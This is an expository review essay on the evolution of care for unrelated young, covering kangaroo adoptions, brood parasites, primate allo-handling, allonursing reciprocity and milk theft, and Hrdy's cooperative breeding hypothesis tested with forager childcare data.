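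Kin selection does not explain these adoptions. Adopters and their adopted young had an average relatedness of −0.03, no higher than that of two random kangaroos, compared with 0.48 for mothers and their own young. The adopters were also not close relatives or regular companions of the birth mothers. Practice at mothering is an unlikely motive, because only one adopter was a young first-time mother. Adopted young did not survive any better than others.

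Four of the 11 adoptions came from two pairs of mothers who swapped young. The mothers probably weren't cooperating, because they spent very little time near each other and could hardly have checked that the other was caring for their young. In four other cases the adopter's own young disappeared. Three of these young were tagged, so the researchers would have noticed if another female had taken them in. One mother, after another female's young had occupied her pouch, kicked at her own when it tried to follow her. The researchers caught another mother with two young in her pouch, and she later abandoned her own.

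Adoption was more likely in years when many females carried large pouch young, as the acceptance rule predicts, although the estimate comes from only 43 yearly records of the same 11 females. The mother's age and condition made no difference.

Kangaroo mothers normally sniff a young before letting it into the pouch and drive off strangers. King and colleagues suspect that mix-ups happen during disturbances, when a female lets in whichever young arrives and flees without checking it. Once inside, the young may take on her smell. A young that cannot find a pouch will die of exposure overnight, so it has a strong reason to try a stranger's. This explanation is plausible, but the role of disturbances is a guess. Catching and tagging kangaroos also disturbs them, so the research itself may have caused some of the mix-ups.

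A mistake could mean death for the mother's own young, in which case C is about as large as B and the threshold rises to one half. But 97 percent of the young in the study grew up with their own mothers. Even if strangers are overrepresented among those that dive into a pouch during a panic, p is probably still well above one half, and a mother who stopped to check might lose her young anyway. The study also found no sign that adopting harmed later breeding. The next year, 82 percent of adopters raised a large pouch young, compared with 53 percent of females in general, though the difference could be chance.

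The fate of known orphans is the best evidence that these were mistakes. Twelve young lost their mothers during the study. No female adopted or nursed any of them, and most were aggressive towards them. If females were generally willing to care for needy young, they would have saved at least a few. But the comparison isn't perfect, because the orphans were 12 to 17 months old, and a female has time to inspect a large young on the ground. Nobody knows whether she would refuse a nine-month-old orphan that was already halfway into her pouch.

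### Seals, and the infant's side of the matter

Northern elephant seals breed on crowded beaches, where fights between males and storm waves often separate pups from their mothers. The lost pups try to nurse from any female that will let them. According to Pierotti, the share of females raising an unrelated pup ranges from 5 or 10 percent in some years to more than 90 percent in others. Female Hawaiian monk seals are also more likely to nurse strangers' pups where density is higher.

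In both species, the same females also attack strange pups, biting them on the head and tossing them away. Such attacks by breeding females are the main cause of death among newborn pups. Pierotti explains this mix of care and aggression as an arms race between generations. Selection favours lost young that are good at getting care from strangers, and adults that are good at withholding it. The young should often win, because a pup that fails will die, whereas an adult that fails usually loses only time and energy.

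The hypothesis predicts that adults should attack young when they can be sure the young are not theirs. Black-tailed prairie dogs fit this prediction well. Nursing females enter other females' burrows and kill more than 30 percent of all litters, including those of close kin. Once the surviving pups come above ground and mix, the same females often suckle strangers without apparent discrimination. A female can be sure that pups in another's burrow are not hers, but once the litters mix, any pup she meets could be her own. Killing the neighbours' young may also leave more food or space for her own, but competition alone would not explain why she stops when the pups emerge, let alone why she feeds them.

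If adoption is a mistake, as the misdirection view holds, selection might be expected to have eliminated it. It persists partly because selection on the infants favors those that get adopted.

### Cuckoos and the price of suspicion

Brood parasites, which leave their eggs for other birds to raise, are the most extreme example of young exploiting adults' parental care. Ligon and Stacey consider them perhaps the best evidence that feeding is a response to a general stimulus, since their chicks exploit hundreds of species by presenting little more than a begging mouth in the right place.

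It seems that hosts should evolve to reject the intruder, and some do. But suspicion has a price. Imagine a host whose clutch is worth 10 and which would lose all of it to a parasite. It could desert any nest with an odd-looking egg and lay again elsewhere, which we can suppose would save the full 10. If it always spots a parasite's egg but also misjudges one in ten of its own clutches, the result depends on how common parasites are:

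| Nests with a parasite's egg | Average loss from deserting its own clutch | Average saving from avoiding parasites | Does suspicion pay? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 percent | 0.95 × 0.1 × 10 = 0.95 | 0.05 × 10 = 0.5 | No |
| 20 percent | 0.8 × 0.1 × 10 = 0.8 | 0.2 × 10 = 2 | Yes |

If fewer than about 9 percent of nests are parasitised, a host does better to accept every egg, even though parasitism ruins its brood when it happens. Hosts may also lack a defence because they met the parasite too recently to have evolved one. A young cuckoo usually pushes the host's own eggs or chicks out of the nest soon after hatching, so by the time the cuckoo is large and conspicuous, throwing it out would save the host only the remaining weeks of feeding.

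For the same reason, selection is unlikely to weaken the feeding response itself. Ligon and Stacey point out that nearly every bird that hatches might one day be a parent. A bird that was slow to feed any chick, including a stranger's, would raise fewer young of its own.

### Adopting another species

Animals sometimes care for infants of other species. In Brazil, a group of wild capuchin monkeys took in an infant common marmoset, a much smaller monkey. It stayed for at least ten months, and two females mothered it in turn while the rest of the group tolerated it. In French Polynesia, a bottlenose dolphin that already had a calf also cared for a young melon-headed whale. Relatedness cannot explain either case, and a marmoset is unlikely to become a useful ally. It is also hard to believe that an animal could mistake an infant of another species for its own for months. The obvious candidate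 is a broad response to infants, like the one that led Brehm's baboon to carry off kittens.

If such a response were general, primates should be drawn more to the young of other species than to the adults. Grueter, Roncin and colleagues (2026), in *Heterospecific social behavior in primates*, tested this in a review of 427 social contacts between primates and other species, gathered from the literature, a survey of researchers, and photographs and videos. Most of the contact was play or grooming. Adult primates showed no preference for either age group. In the 81 friendly approaches they made where the partner's age was known, 44 partners were adults and 37 were immature. Adult females, the most likely carers, approached adults in 25 of 34 cases.

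This counts against the idea that an infant's looks are enough to attract a primate of another species. But it is weaker evidence about care than it seems, because grooming a full-grown deer is not parental behaviour, and one would not expect a response to infants to govern it. Grueter and colleagues also point out that mothers may keep their infants out of reach. It is impossible to tell whether the monkeys were ignoring infants without knowing how many were within reach.

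The review also describes a case in which attraction to an infant did not lead to competent care. Three female spider monkeys took turns carrying an infant howler monkey, which they had possibly stolen, and pulled it from each other by the limbs. One rested for half an hour with the infant pinned beneath her while it cried. The infant died soon afterwards. A parental response that infants of other species can trigger may be enough to make an animal pick one up, but the capuchins' ten months of mothering required much more.

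Grueter and colleagues see long cross-species adoptions as the closest parallel to human pet-keeping. They mention Koko, a captive gorilla who cradled and groomed a kitten, and a macaque in an Israeli zoo that protected a chicken. Pet-keeping could be misdirected parental care, since people feed and nurse pets for years even though they know the animals are not children. But pets also provide company, stress relief and exercise. Owners may therefore be responding to pets as they would to children, getting something useful in return, or both.

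### What the view rules out

One objection to this explanation is that it can be applied to any act of care that nobody can otherwise explain, so that failing to find a benefit counts as evidence for it. *A Leopard Cub (Panthera pardus kotiya) Adopted by Kin and Non‐Kin Leopardesses* (Silva, Wattegedera and colleagues, 2025) describes a case that more than one explanation loosely fits. In Sri Lanka, an unrelated female with two cubs of her own took in a ten-month-old male. Silva and colleagues favour mutual benefit, because on three occasions he helped her to hunt by alarming a herd of deer, but they allow a remote chance that she mistook him for a survivor of her previous litter. Those cubs were three months old in July 2020, so they would have been about 18 months old in October 2021, when she was first seen with the adopted male. He was far too young to be one of them, but it is unclear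 whether a leopard would notice.

The complaint is fair against misdirection as a label for leftovers. It is less fair against the view in its full form, which rules out quite a lot:

- Carers should not reliably do better than similar animals that do not care for strangers. The finches passed this test, but only because the sample was too small to make anything of the helpers' success in finding mates.
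- Care should be commonest where the parental response is already active or mix-ups are easy. All 11 kangaroo adopters were already producing milk. If females without young had adopted just as often, the view would be in trouble.
- Animals that can tell strangers from their own, and normally do so, should not give strangers lasting and costly care. The kangaroos' treatment of orphans fits. The wild bonobos that adopted infants from another social group do not, at least if the explanation is mistaken identity.
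- There should be no equipment whose only use is in caring for others' young. The physiological changes in some helping birds break this rule, so in those species helping is no longer just a by-product.
- Where strangers are common, costly and easy to recognise, carers should evolve to refuse them, as acorn woodpeckers have.

Human adoption clearly breaks the third of these rules, since adoptive parents usually know from the start that the child is not biologically theirs. For people, that leaves the broader claim that infants move us even when we know they are not our own. This could well explain why someone picks up a stranger's crying baby. It less obviously explains why adoptive parents spend the next eighteen years raising a child, since they have plenty of time to reconsider.

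## The case that carers gain from the young they look after

Care for a stranger's infant can be a mistake, but it can also evolve if the direct benefit to the carer (D) is larger than what the carer loses by helping (C). Biologists have proposed five main benefits, and each should lead different individuals to provide care.

| Proposed gain | Who should care most | Which young they should prefer | Most direct test |
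|---|---|---|---|
| Practice at mothering | Females that have not yet given birth | Any small infant | Do practised females lose fewer of their first infants? |
| A future ally | Animals that will live near the infant for years | Infants likely to become powerful | Does the infant later support its carer more than it supports others? |
| Returned favours | Mothers with young of their own | The young of mothers that have helped them | Does a mother stop helping a partner that stops helping her? |
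| A larger group | Members of small groups | Any infant likely to stay | Do carers live longer or breed more because the infant joined? |
| Access to mates | Adult males | Infants near females that may mate again | Do caring males go on to sire more offspring? |

### Practice at mothering

In many social mammals, first-time mothers are more likely than experienced ones to lose a newborn. *Commentary on the Adaptive Significance of Sociality Around Parturition Events* notes that researchers often attribute this to inexperience and the strain of a first birth. If inexperience is part of the reason, a young female could gain by practising care on other females' infants.

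Dunayer and Berman (2018) report in *Infant Handling Among Primates* that the learning-to-mother hypothesis has received far more attention than any other explanation of infant handling. It predicts that young females without offspring handle infants more than experienced mothers do, and that females with more practice handling infants are better at raising their firstborn.

Suppose that practice raises a first infant's chance of survival from 50 to 60 percent, so that the gain D is 0.1 offspring. A female who holds a neighbour's baby for ten minutes surely loses less than that, but one who has one fewer infant of her own because she adopts loses about ten times as much. So practice can explain brief handling much more easily than it can explain adoption, and it cannot explain adoption by experienced mothers at all.

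Young females without offspring are the keenest to handle infants in vervets, blue monkeys, several macaques and some langurs, but many of them may be handling their own siblings. In a study of rhesus macaques, siblings and grandmothers handled an infant for 3.44 percent of the time they spent near it, compared with 0.66 percent for unrelated animals. Blue monkeys are better evidence that carers themselves gain, because kinship makes no difference to who handles whom. Kinship also makes no difference among female Tibetan macaques, according to *Bridging may help young female Tibetan macaques*. Two adult or juvenile Tibetan macaques sometimes lift an infant between them, and females that have never given birth start these encounters more often than mothers do.

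Other species do not fit this pattern. Experienced mothers do most of the handling in patas monkeys and capped langurs, and females with young infants of their own did most of it in one study of chacma baboons. The baboons' behavior looks more like misdirected maternal care, since their maternal response was already active. The langurs are harder to interpret because mothers often refuse to hand their infants to inexperienced females, so young females may want practice but not get it.

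The evidence on whether practice works is also mixed. The best support comes from vervets. Young females carried infants more skilfully after a single season, and those that had spent more time carrying were later more likely to have surviving offspring of their own. But in bonnet macaques, Joan Silk found no link between early handling and later success, and the few juveniles whose first infants survived had handled infants less than the others. Dunayer and Berman suggest that macaques get little useful practice because they mostly touch, sniff and groom infants instead of carrying them. That seems reasonable, but it doesn't explain why, in Hanuman langurs, older juveniles and adults carried infants less adeptly and handled them more aggressively than younger females did.

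Even the vervet result is a correlation. A healthy young female with a strong interest in infants might carry them more often and also become a better mother, even if the carrying didn't improve her mothering. *Lonely, stressed-out moms* points out that primates that grow up in captivity without normal company are often incompetent mothers and may reject their infants, but these animals missed much more than practice with infants. A better experiment would keep young females in normal groups and vary only their access to infants.

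### A future ally

An infant might repay its carer years later by grooming her or taking her side in fights. If so, adult male chimpanzees should prefer male orphans, who could grow up to be their allies. More generally, carers should choose infants with good prospects, and in several monkey species they do seem to prefer the infants of high-ranking mothers. Misdirected parental care alone does not explain that preference. In bonnet macaques and wedge-capped capuchins, however, females mostly handle the infants of mothers they outrank. These infants are less likely to become powerful allies, but their mothers are less able to refuse.

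Dunayer and Berman tested part of this idea in free-ranging rhesus macaques. By 25 to 30 weeks of age, infants had stronger bonds with their most frequent early handlers than kinship, age, sex and rank would predict. They measured handling relative to the time a handler spent near the infant, so the result does not simply reflect who was nearby. In capped langurs, by contrast, mothers and the females that carried their infants did not become closer companions.

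Good relationships probably benefit the animals that have them. *Social bonds of female baboons enhance infant survival* (2003) used 16 years of records to show that the infants of more sociable females survived better, whatever the mother's rank. But nobody seems to have followed one set of infants long enough to show that handling creates a bond, that the bond lasts into adulthood, and that the handler raises more offspring because of it. The evidence for these steps comes from different species.

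### Returned favours and stolen milk

Milk is the most expensive thing a female mammal can give to another's young, which makes allonursing a hard test for any explanation. One proposal is that mothers take turns. Suppose that feeding another female's calf costs a mother c, that a calf's own mother gains b when someone else feeds it, and that w is the chance that she returns the favour. Feeding the calf then pays if

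wb > c

This is Hamilton's rule with relatedness replaced by the chance that the favour is returned. If b is 3 and c is 1, a mother gains from the favour as long as the other mother returns it more than a third of the time. This only works if b is larger than c, which is plausible when one calf is hungry while its mother is away and the other female has milk to spare. If two well-fed mothers swap equal feeds, neither gains.

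MacLeod and Lukas (2014), in *Revisiting non-offspring nursing*, compared 119 species of wild mammals that live in groups. They found that allonursing, the nursing of another female's young, was no more common in species whose groups consist of closer kin, as it should be if gains through relatives decided where it evolved. In 34 of the species, a single female does most of the breeding and others help her. In the other 85, females that allonurse usually have young of their own. Average relatedness was 0.42 in the first set and 0.17 in the second, but allonursing occurred in 29 percent of species in the first and 45 percent in the second, a difference that could be due to chance. Relatedness did not predict allonursing within either set.

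Among species without a single main breeder, allonursing is more common in those that bear litters (21 of 32, or 66 percent) than in those that bear one infant at a time (16 of 51, or 31 percent). For a mother already nursing six pups, one more takes only a small share of her milk, and if she has lost a pup she may have milk left over.

MacLeod and Lukas conclude that allonursing depends more on how little the nursing female loses than on how much she gains. This does little to support reciprocity, because a small loss makes allonursing easier to explain under every hypothesis, including misdirected care, since mistakes then do less harm. The relatedness result is also weaker than it sounds, because they had relatedness figures for only 44 species, few if any of them primates, and most of the females they compared lived with at least some kin.

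Nursing another female's pups can have a small cost. MacLeod and Clutton-Brock, in *Low costs of allonursing in meerkats*, found that meerkat helpers lost no more weight overnight when they were nursing another female's pups, but over the whole breeding attempt they did not gain weight as other helpers did. The benefit may be even smaller. Heldstab, van Schaik and Isler (2017), in *Getting fat or getting help*, cite a study in which meerkat pups that received this extra milk were no heavier and survived no better, and their mothers were in no better condition. If the benefit (b) is close to zero, the helper has done no favour that could be returned.

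Reindeer are a better candidate, because calves that get more milk from other females do gain more weight. *Evidence suggesting that reindeer mothers allonurse according to the direct reciprocity* (Engelhardt, Weladji and colleagues, 2023) reports 1,383 bouts of allonursing in 2012 among 25 semi-domesticated reindeer mothers in northern Finland. The more often a mother's calf had fed from another female, the more often she fed that female's calf. The study's model predicted that a mother would give 2.6 feeds if her own calf had received one from the other female, and 5.3 if it had received fifteen. The pattern did not appear in either of two groups of eight mothers in 2013, though these groups provided only 161 bouts in total.

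Relatedness made no difference in any of the groups, but it varied too little for a strong test. Even the 2013 group that the researchers chose for its closer relatedness averaged only 0.024, far below the level for first cousins.

Engelhardt and colleagues also found that mothers whose calves received more feeds overall gave more feeds overall. They interpret this as a simpler rule, in which an animal helped by anyone becomes more willing to help anyone, so a reindeer would not need to remember who had helped her. But the correlation does not show that receiving help caused mothers to give it. Two mothers that graze side by side give each other's calves equal chances to feed, and the model did not account for the time each pair spent together.

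Those calves might also be stealing milk. Reindeer mothers refused nearly all attempts by other calves to feed before their own calf had started, and most attempts came after it had started. If another calf sneaks milk while the mother is nursing her own, that milk is a loss to her rather than an investment. MacLeod and Lukas think theft best explains allonursing in species that bear one infant at a time, including reindeer and giraffes.

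Gloneková, Brandlová and Pluháček (2021), in *Further behavioural parameters support reciprocity and milk theft*, found signs of both reciprocity and theft in 22 female giraffes and 47 calves at four Czech zoos. Females that often nursed each other's calves tended to do so about equally. They also nursed related calves more often, but reciprocity explained the pattern better than kinship did. The signs of theft were that other females' calves usually joined a female already nursing her own calf, and that they kept trying to feed as they grew older, even as her own calf lost interest.

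The giraffes probably did not mistake other calves for their own, since they let their own feed for longer. They were not practising for motherhood either, because females that had borne more calves spent more time nursing other females' calves. An earlier study of giraffes, which measured how often females refused calves, had found no sign of matching between pairs. Gloneková and colleagues suggest that calves try to suckle from any female and females decide which calves to tolerate. Milk theft and reciprocity could then occur together. Zoo giraffes also have unlimited food and little space, so tolerating other females' calves may be less of a burden than it would be in the wild.

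Researchers could test whether this is reciprocity or milk theft by keeping one mother from nursing her partner's calf for a few weeks. If the partner has been reciprocating, she should become less willing to feed the first mother's calf, but if that calf has been stealing milk, it should continue as before.

### A larger group

An extra infant may eventually help its carers watch for predators. Mota-Rojas, Marcet-Rius and colleagues (2021), in *Allonursing in Wild and Farm Animals*, list more efficient foraging and better predator detection among the advantages of rearing young communally.

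The difficulty is that the whole group shares the gain while the carer alone bears the loss. Suppose that one more adult adds 0.02 offspring to the lifetime success of each of 20 members. The group gains 0.4 offspring, but the carer gains only 0.02, so caring benefits her only if it reduces her own lifetime success by less than that. Even then, she would do better if someone else did it. The infant must also survive for months or years before it can serve as a lookout. The benefit of a larger group is therefore a more convincing reason to tolerate an extra infant than to adopt one.

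If this benefit mattered much, allonursing should be most common in small groups, where each new member makes the most difference. Engelhardt and colleagues cite an earlier survey that found this pattern in species that bear litters, but the opposite in species that bear single young. A calf in a larger group also has more females to steal milk from, which may explain the second result.

### Male gorillas and their infant companions

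Male mountain gorillas groom infants and rest in contact with them, whether or not the infants are their own. Females may prefer to mate with such males, perhaps because a tolerant male is also a good protector. Protection matters because about 20 percent of infants that die are killed by males, nearly always from outside the group.

Rosenbaum, Vigilant and colleagues (2018), in *Caring for infants is associated with increased reproductive success*, studied 23 male mountain gorillas in three groups in Rwanda. They measured how much time each male spent grooming and resting with infants in 2003 and 2004, and used DNA to count the infants each had sired by 2014, a total of 109 for all the males. Males in the top third for contact with infants could expect to sire 5.5 times as many offspring over their reproductive careers as males in the bottom third, while those in the middle third could expect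 to sire 1.16 times as many.

High rank could instead explain the result, because dominant males sire most infants and infants also seek them out. The researchers controlled for each male's rank when they observed him, the highest rank he ever reached, his age, and the number of infants born in his groups. When they excluded the three males that were dominant at the time, the top third of the remaining 20 could still expect 5.65 times as many offspring as the bottom third. Simply being within two metres of an infant did not predict success, so the result does not just reflect successful males spending time near mothers.

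This is the best evidence that any male primate gains offspring by being friendly to infants in general, but the size of the effect is uncertain because the main model estimates nine effects from 23 males. It is also unclear whether the friendliness came before the offspring, since the 109 infants were born from 1985 onwards and some were born before the observations. Rosenbaum and colleagues reply that males with more offspring present did not spend more time with infants, and that some of the males were only starting to breed. They accept that sociable males might be better at both befriending infants and finding mates. Counting only infants conceived after the observations would be a cleaner test.

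The behaviour may have begun as misdirected care. Mountain gorillas probably lived mostly in groups with one adult male until recently, so a male could safely treat every infant in his group as his own. If females now favour males that are gentle with infants, selection could maintain or even strengthen the behaviour.

Males that care for infants might be courting a particular mother or trying to impress females in general. In crested macaques, males favour the infants of females they are already close to, although *Mother-male bond, but not paternity, influences male-infant affiliation in wild crested macaques* has no data on whether they father more offspring as a result. Human stepfathers could gain in a similar way if caring for a partner's child helps them keep the partner. But *Social groups buffer maternal loss in mountain gorillas* reports that male gorillas also support infants whose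 mothers have died or left, whether or not they are the fathers. If these males are seeking mates, they must be trying to impress other females, since the mother is gone.

### Two adoptions with several explanations

Single adoptions are poor tests because most fit more than one explanation. In 2021, five infant bonnet macaques in two groups in southern India lost their mothers. Adults and juveniles of both sexes held, carried or groomed them, but four disappeared within about three months. The survivor, a male, was the son of his group's highest-ranking female and had the most carers, including the dominant male.

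*Infant adoptions in wild bonnet macaques (Macaca radiata)* finds support for several explanations in these events:

- Young females were the most numerous carers, and some were a season or two from their first birth, as the practice hypothesis predicts. They could have gained practice even from an infant that died.
- The dominant male cared only for the survivor. The researchers think he was probably related to the infant, but they had no genetic data.
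- High-ranking mothers had received more grooming, and their orphans had more carers, so old friendships may have carried over to the infants. The carers might equally have been looking for a well-connected ally.

The researchers rule out mating as the dominant male's motive because the mother was dead, but he could still have been displaying to other females. They also estimate that each additional carer lengthened an orphan's survival by about half. The estimate is very rough because it is based on only five orphans, and the cause may run the other way, since an infant that lives longer has more time to gain carers.

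Genetic data do not necessarily show whether a carer gains from looking after another's young. In 2020 a female golden snub-nosed monkey in China's Qinling Mountains gave birth to a daughter, and about two weeks later observers saw her nursing a second infant. She cared for both about equally and kept the second for seven months. *A Unique Case of Adoption in Golden Snub-Nosed Monkeys* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2024) used DNA to show that she was not related to the second infant. Its mother lived in another family unit, but its father was the dominant male of the adopter's unit. The father of the adopter's own daughter was an outsider.

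Males of this species sometimes kill infants they did not father. Zhao and colleagues suggest that the female adopted the dominant male's infant so that he would also protect, or at least spare, her daughter. This requires the male to treat her daughter better because the female was caring for his infant, and they report no evidence that he did. The explanation would be more plausible if he could not tell the two infants apart.

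Misdirected care is a simpler explanation. The adopter had just given birth and was full of milk, and the infant's mother, who had no earlier offspring, rarely held it. The adopter is unlikely to have been practising, since she had already borne four offspring. Zhao and colleagues also see the adoption as a sign of sophisticated intelligence, but selection could favour such behaviour without the female understanding why it helped. A proper test would be to check whether females whose infants have outside fathers adopt the dominant male's offspring more often than other females do. That would require many adoptions, and this was the first recorded in the species.

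### Why lifetime records matter

The losses from care usually come before the benefits. A juvenile that carries infants loses feeding time immediately, while any benefit comes years later, when she has an infant of her own. A study that stops after one season will therefore record only the loss. Measuring only the benefit can also mislead, because strong animals may both care more and breed more. To test whether D > C, researchers need to compare how many offspring carers raise over their whole lives with how many are raised by similar animals that had the same chance to care but did not.

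Such records are scarce because primates live for decades and often leave the group under study. The gorilla project has run since 1967, but researchers still could not follow every male to the end of his breeding life. One of the 23 was young and low-ranking during the observations but led his own group by 2018, four years after the paternity data ended. In some leaf-eating monkeys, almost every female handles infants before she has her own, which leaves researchers without a comparison group. Adoption is also so rare that even at the rate in eastern grey kangaroos, researchers would have to follow about 1,500 young to see 50 cases.

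## The case that shared child-rearing broadened care in humans

Mothers in every known society have help raising their children, and some of the helpers are not relatives. Wild chimpanzee, gorilla and orangutan mothers refuse nearly all such help. The American anthropologist Sarah Blaffer Hrdy thinks this difference arose because our ancestors came to rely on *cooperative breeding*, in which individuals other than the parents regularly help to carry, guard or feed the young. She thinks this change was under way by about two million years ago. Hrdy argues that cooperative breeding changed what infants had to do to survive and how adults responded to them. If she is right, people can care for a stranger's child partly because their ancestors spent so long looking after one another's children.

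### Hrdy's cooperative breeding hypothesis

The argument begins with how many dependent children a human mother has at once. Human children grow slowly and need food from others for years after weaning, yet forager mothers have a new baby about every three and a half years. If each child is dependent for 14 years, a mother will have four dependent children at once (14 ÷ 3.5). An orangutan mother, by contrast, may nurse one infant for seven years before having another. According to *Simulating the Evolution of the Human Family*, Kim Hill and Magdalena Hurtado, who studied South American foragers, found that a husband and wife could not get enough food for themselves and their children without outside help.

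Larger brains would have made the problem worse, because primates with larger brains mature later and leave longer gaps between births, so their populations grow more slowly. *Cooperative Breeding as a Likely Early Catalyst of Human Evolution* (Burkart, Cerrito and colleagues, 2025) cites an estimate that a primate species whose mothers get no help would die out if its brains grew much beyond 665 cubic centimetres. Female gorillas average 434 and women 1,213. On this view, our ancestors could pass the limit only because helpers fed their children, which let mothers wean each baby sooner and conceive again. Fossil teeth suggest that earlier weaning came before large brains, which fits this account. But the limit is an extrapolation from living primates, and teeth cannot show who fed a child after it stopped nursing.

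Others could help raise an infant only if its mother let them. Wild ape mothers keep their infants in almost constant contact with their bodies for the first six months, and some carry a dead infant for days. Hrdy and Burkart (2020), in *The emergence of emotionally modern humans*, propose that early human mothers grew more tolerant of others' help as they came to need it, and that their devotion to their infants also became more conditional. A mother without support might leave more descendants if she gave up a weak newborn and conceived again in better times. Mothers in many traditional societies have abandoned newborns they considered defective.

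Human infants, unlike baby chimpanzees, could then no longer take their mother's care for granted and had to attract other carers as well. Hrdy and Burkart think this helps to explain why fat makes up 10 to 14 percent of a human newborn's body weight, compared with 3 to 4 percent in chimpanzees, because plumpness is a sign of health. They give a similar explanation for babbling, which starts at about the age when forager children begin to get food from people other than their mothers. Marmosets, small South American monkeys, also share infant care. Their young make comparable streams of noise, and adults are more likely to approach them when they do. Human infants can also become attached to several carers. The anthropologist Courtney Meehan counted an average of six attachment figures per child among the Aka, foragers in central Africa.

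In the last step, adults who responded to infants' appeals would have kept more of the group's children alive. Selection would favour this if the children were mostly relatives or if the carers gained in some other way. Hrdy and Burkart say that one condition for shared care is a group that contains close relatives, and they expect the early helpers to have included probable fathers and the mother's kin. So the hypothesis begins with kin selection and needs a further argument to explain care for non-kin.

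Burkart, Allon and colleagues (2014), in *The evolutionary origin of human hyper-cooperation*, suggest how helping could have extended beyond relatives. When unrelated animals join a group of cooperative breeders, they often behave just like the related helpers. Human groups also contain several couples, and people have obligations to their spouse's relatives, who are not their genetic kin. A willingness to help that first evolved among relatives could therefore have spread to everyone in the group. This is close to the idea of misdirected care, but Hrdy's hypothesis adds a reason to expect an especially broad response in humans.

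Hrdy and Burkart admit that much of this is speculative. Some of their evidence comes from captive chimpanzees that had attentive human carers as well as their own mothers. These chimpanzees became more eager to help others than wild chimpanzees are. This supports the claim that having several carers makes a young ape more attentive to others, but it also suggests that some of the difference between people and apes comes from upbringing rather than evolution.

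### Why forager camps contain so many non-kin

How far care extends beyond kin depends partly on who is nearby. Anthropologists look to present-day foragers for clues about the past because people lived by hunting and gathering for most of human history, although today's foragers are modern people with long histories of their own. In 2011, Hill and colleagues described a surprising number of unrelated people living together in camps across many foraging societies. Mark Dyble and colleagues argued in 2015 that equality between the sexes can explain this pattern.

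If men alone decided where to live, brothers could stay together, and a child would grow up among uncles and cousins. But when husbands and wives have an equal say, each will sometimes live near a brother or sister. Suppose a child's parents camp with the mother's brother. His wife brings her sister, whose husband brings his own brother. Each of the five adults besides the parents has a spouse or sibling in the camp, but only the uncle is related to the child (r = 0.25). Families also move often, which mixes the camps further.

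This matters for Hrdy's hypothesis because indiscriminate help would seldom reach relatives in such a camp. In the example, the five adults have an average relatedness to the child of 0.05, so by Hamilton's rule their help would have to benefit the child by more than 20 times what the helper loses. Watching a toddler for ten minutes might meet that condition, but adopting one would not. If ancestral camps were like these, selection would have favored broad and demanding care only if the carer also benefited directly. If they contained more kin, this problem is smaller, but present-day foragers are then a poorer guide to how the response evolved.

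Camp membership also limits the help that children get from grandmothers. In *Hunter–Gatherer children's close-proximity networks*, Chaudhary, Page and colleagues (2024) found that about 45 percent of children under four had a grandmother in camp among the Agta of the Philippines, compared with 66 percent among the BaYaka of the Republic of Congo. Agta women also keep having babies until later in life, so only 37 percent of the Agta grandmothers who lived near a grandchild had no dependent children of their own, compared with 73 percent of such BaYaka grandmothers.

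### Who looks after forager infants

*Sensitive responsiveness and multiple caregiving networks among Mbendjele BaYaka hunter-gatherers* (2023) examines how people in one BaYaka group respond to infants. According to Archaeology (2023), children often had more than 10 carers and sometimes more than 20, and these people helped the mother respond to more than half of her baby's cries. The lead researcher, Nikhil Chaudhary, and his team infer that infants in ancient foraging groups probably received about nine hours of attentive care and physical contact a day, from around 15 people. But the number of carers does not show how much non-kin do, because a few relatives could still provide most of the hours.

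Chaudhary and another team had collected data in 2014 that separate kin from non-kin. Everyone in six Agta and three BaYaka camps wore a small radio device for five to nine days. Each device sent a signal every two minutes, and any other device within three metres recorded it. This produced a nearly continuous daytime record of who was close to each of 49 children under four. Mothers accounted for only 22 percent of the children's contacts among the Agta and 21 percent among the BaYaka. They could still have been nearby for most of the day, because a child who sits with its mother and four other people has five contacts at once.

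Siblings and unrelated campmates each accounted for about 30 percent of the contacts with people other than the mother. All relatives, including siblings and fathers, made up about 70 percent. Chaudhary and colleagues counted anyone less closely related than a first cousin as unrelated, so some "unrelated" campmates may have been distant kin.

Unlike the study of fostered children in Vanuatu, this study allows a rough estimate of how many non-kin were available. An Agta child had about 30 potential carers in camp and a BaYaka child about 42, and often more than 20 of them were unrelated to the child. Non-kin were therefore probably at least half of the potential carers, but they accounted for less than a third of the contacts.

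The average unrelated campmate accounted for less than 2 percent, the lowest figure for any kind of carer, but a child's three closest unrelated companions together accounted for about 20 percent. The closest of them spent more time near the child than an average relative with an r of 0.25, such as an aunt or grandparent, although this difference was statistically clear only among the Agta. Most of the contact with non-kin therefore came from two or three people.

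Being near a child is also the kind of care that takes the least effort, and the devices could not distinguish it from carrying or feeding. In *Testing adaptive hypotheses of alloparenting in Agta foragers*, Page, Thomas and colleagues (2019) followed 40 Agta children in person to see what carers did. In more than 60 percent of interactions the carer was only close by, and only about 10 percent involved more demanding care such as carrying, grooming or play. Sitting near a toddler does free the mother to work, but non-kin may well do less than 30 percent of the carrying and feeding.

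Chaudhary and colleagues found similar totals in other foraging societies, including the Efe of central Africa and the Hadza of Tanzania, where unrelated people provided 30 to 40 percent of the care not given by mothers. These studies did not all measure the same thing. The Hadza figure comes from research on who held infants and toddlers, so non-kin in at least one society do a good deal of the more demanding work, although closer relatives carried children more. The shares of care from fathers and grandmothers varied much more between societies. Aka fathers give more hands-on care than fathers in any other society on record, while grandmothers' share ranged from 2 percent among the Agta to 21 percent elsewhere.

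### Kinship and reciprocity among the Agta

Page and colleagues also compared the predictions of four explanations for why the Agta help: kin selection, reciprocity, practice at mothering, and display by men to attract mates. They used the radio devices to count how often 147 people came within 1.5 metres of 85 children under 11, which gave 1,701 pairs of carer and child. Each carer had to be at least six years old and at least five years older than the child.

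Page and colleagues measured reciprocity by how much care they had observed the child's household giving to children in the carer's household. At first, kinship and reciprocity seemed about equally important. A large increase in either (two standard deviations) went with about 18 percent more interactions. But the effect of kinship came mostly from siblings who lived with the child. When the researchers looked only at carers from other households, the effect of kinship fell to less than 2 percent, while the effect of reciprocity stayed at 18 percent.

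They then asked whether carers responded more to households in need, meaning those with many young children for each person old enough to help. In the ratios below, 1.00 means no effect and 1.49 means 49 percent more interactions.

| Carer's relation to the child | Effect of the household's need | Effect of care received in return |
|---|---|---|
| Sibling | 1.49 | 1.18 |
| More distant kin | 1.04 | 1.21 |
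| Non-kin | 1.01 | 1.29 |

Siblings spent more time with children whose households were short of carers, as kin selection predicts. Non-kin did not, but they responded most strongly to whether the child's household had helped theirs. Page and colleagues suggest that people avoid unrelated households with many small children because those households are unlikely to help in return.

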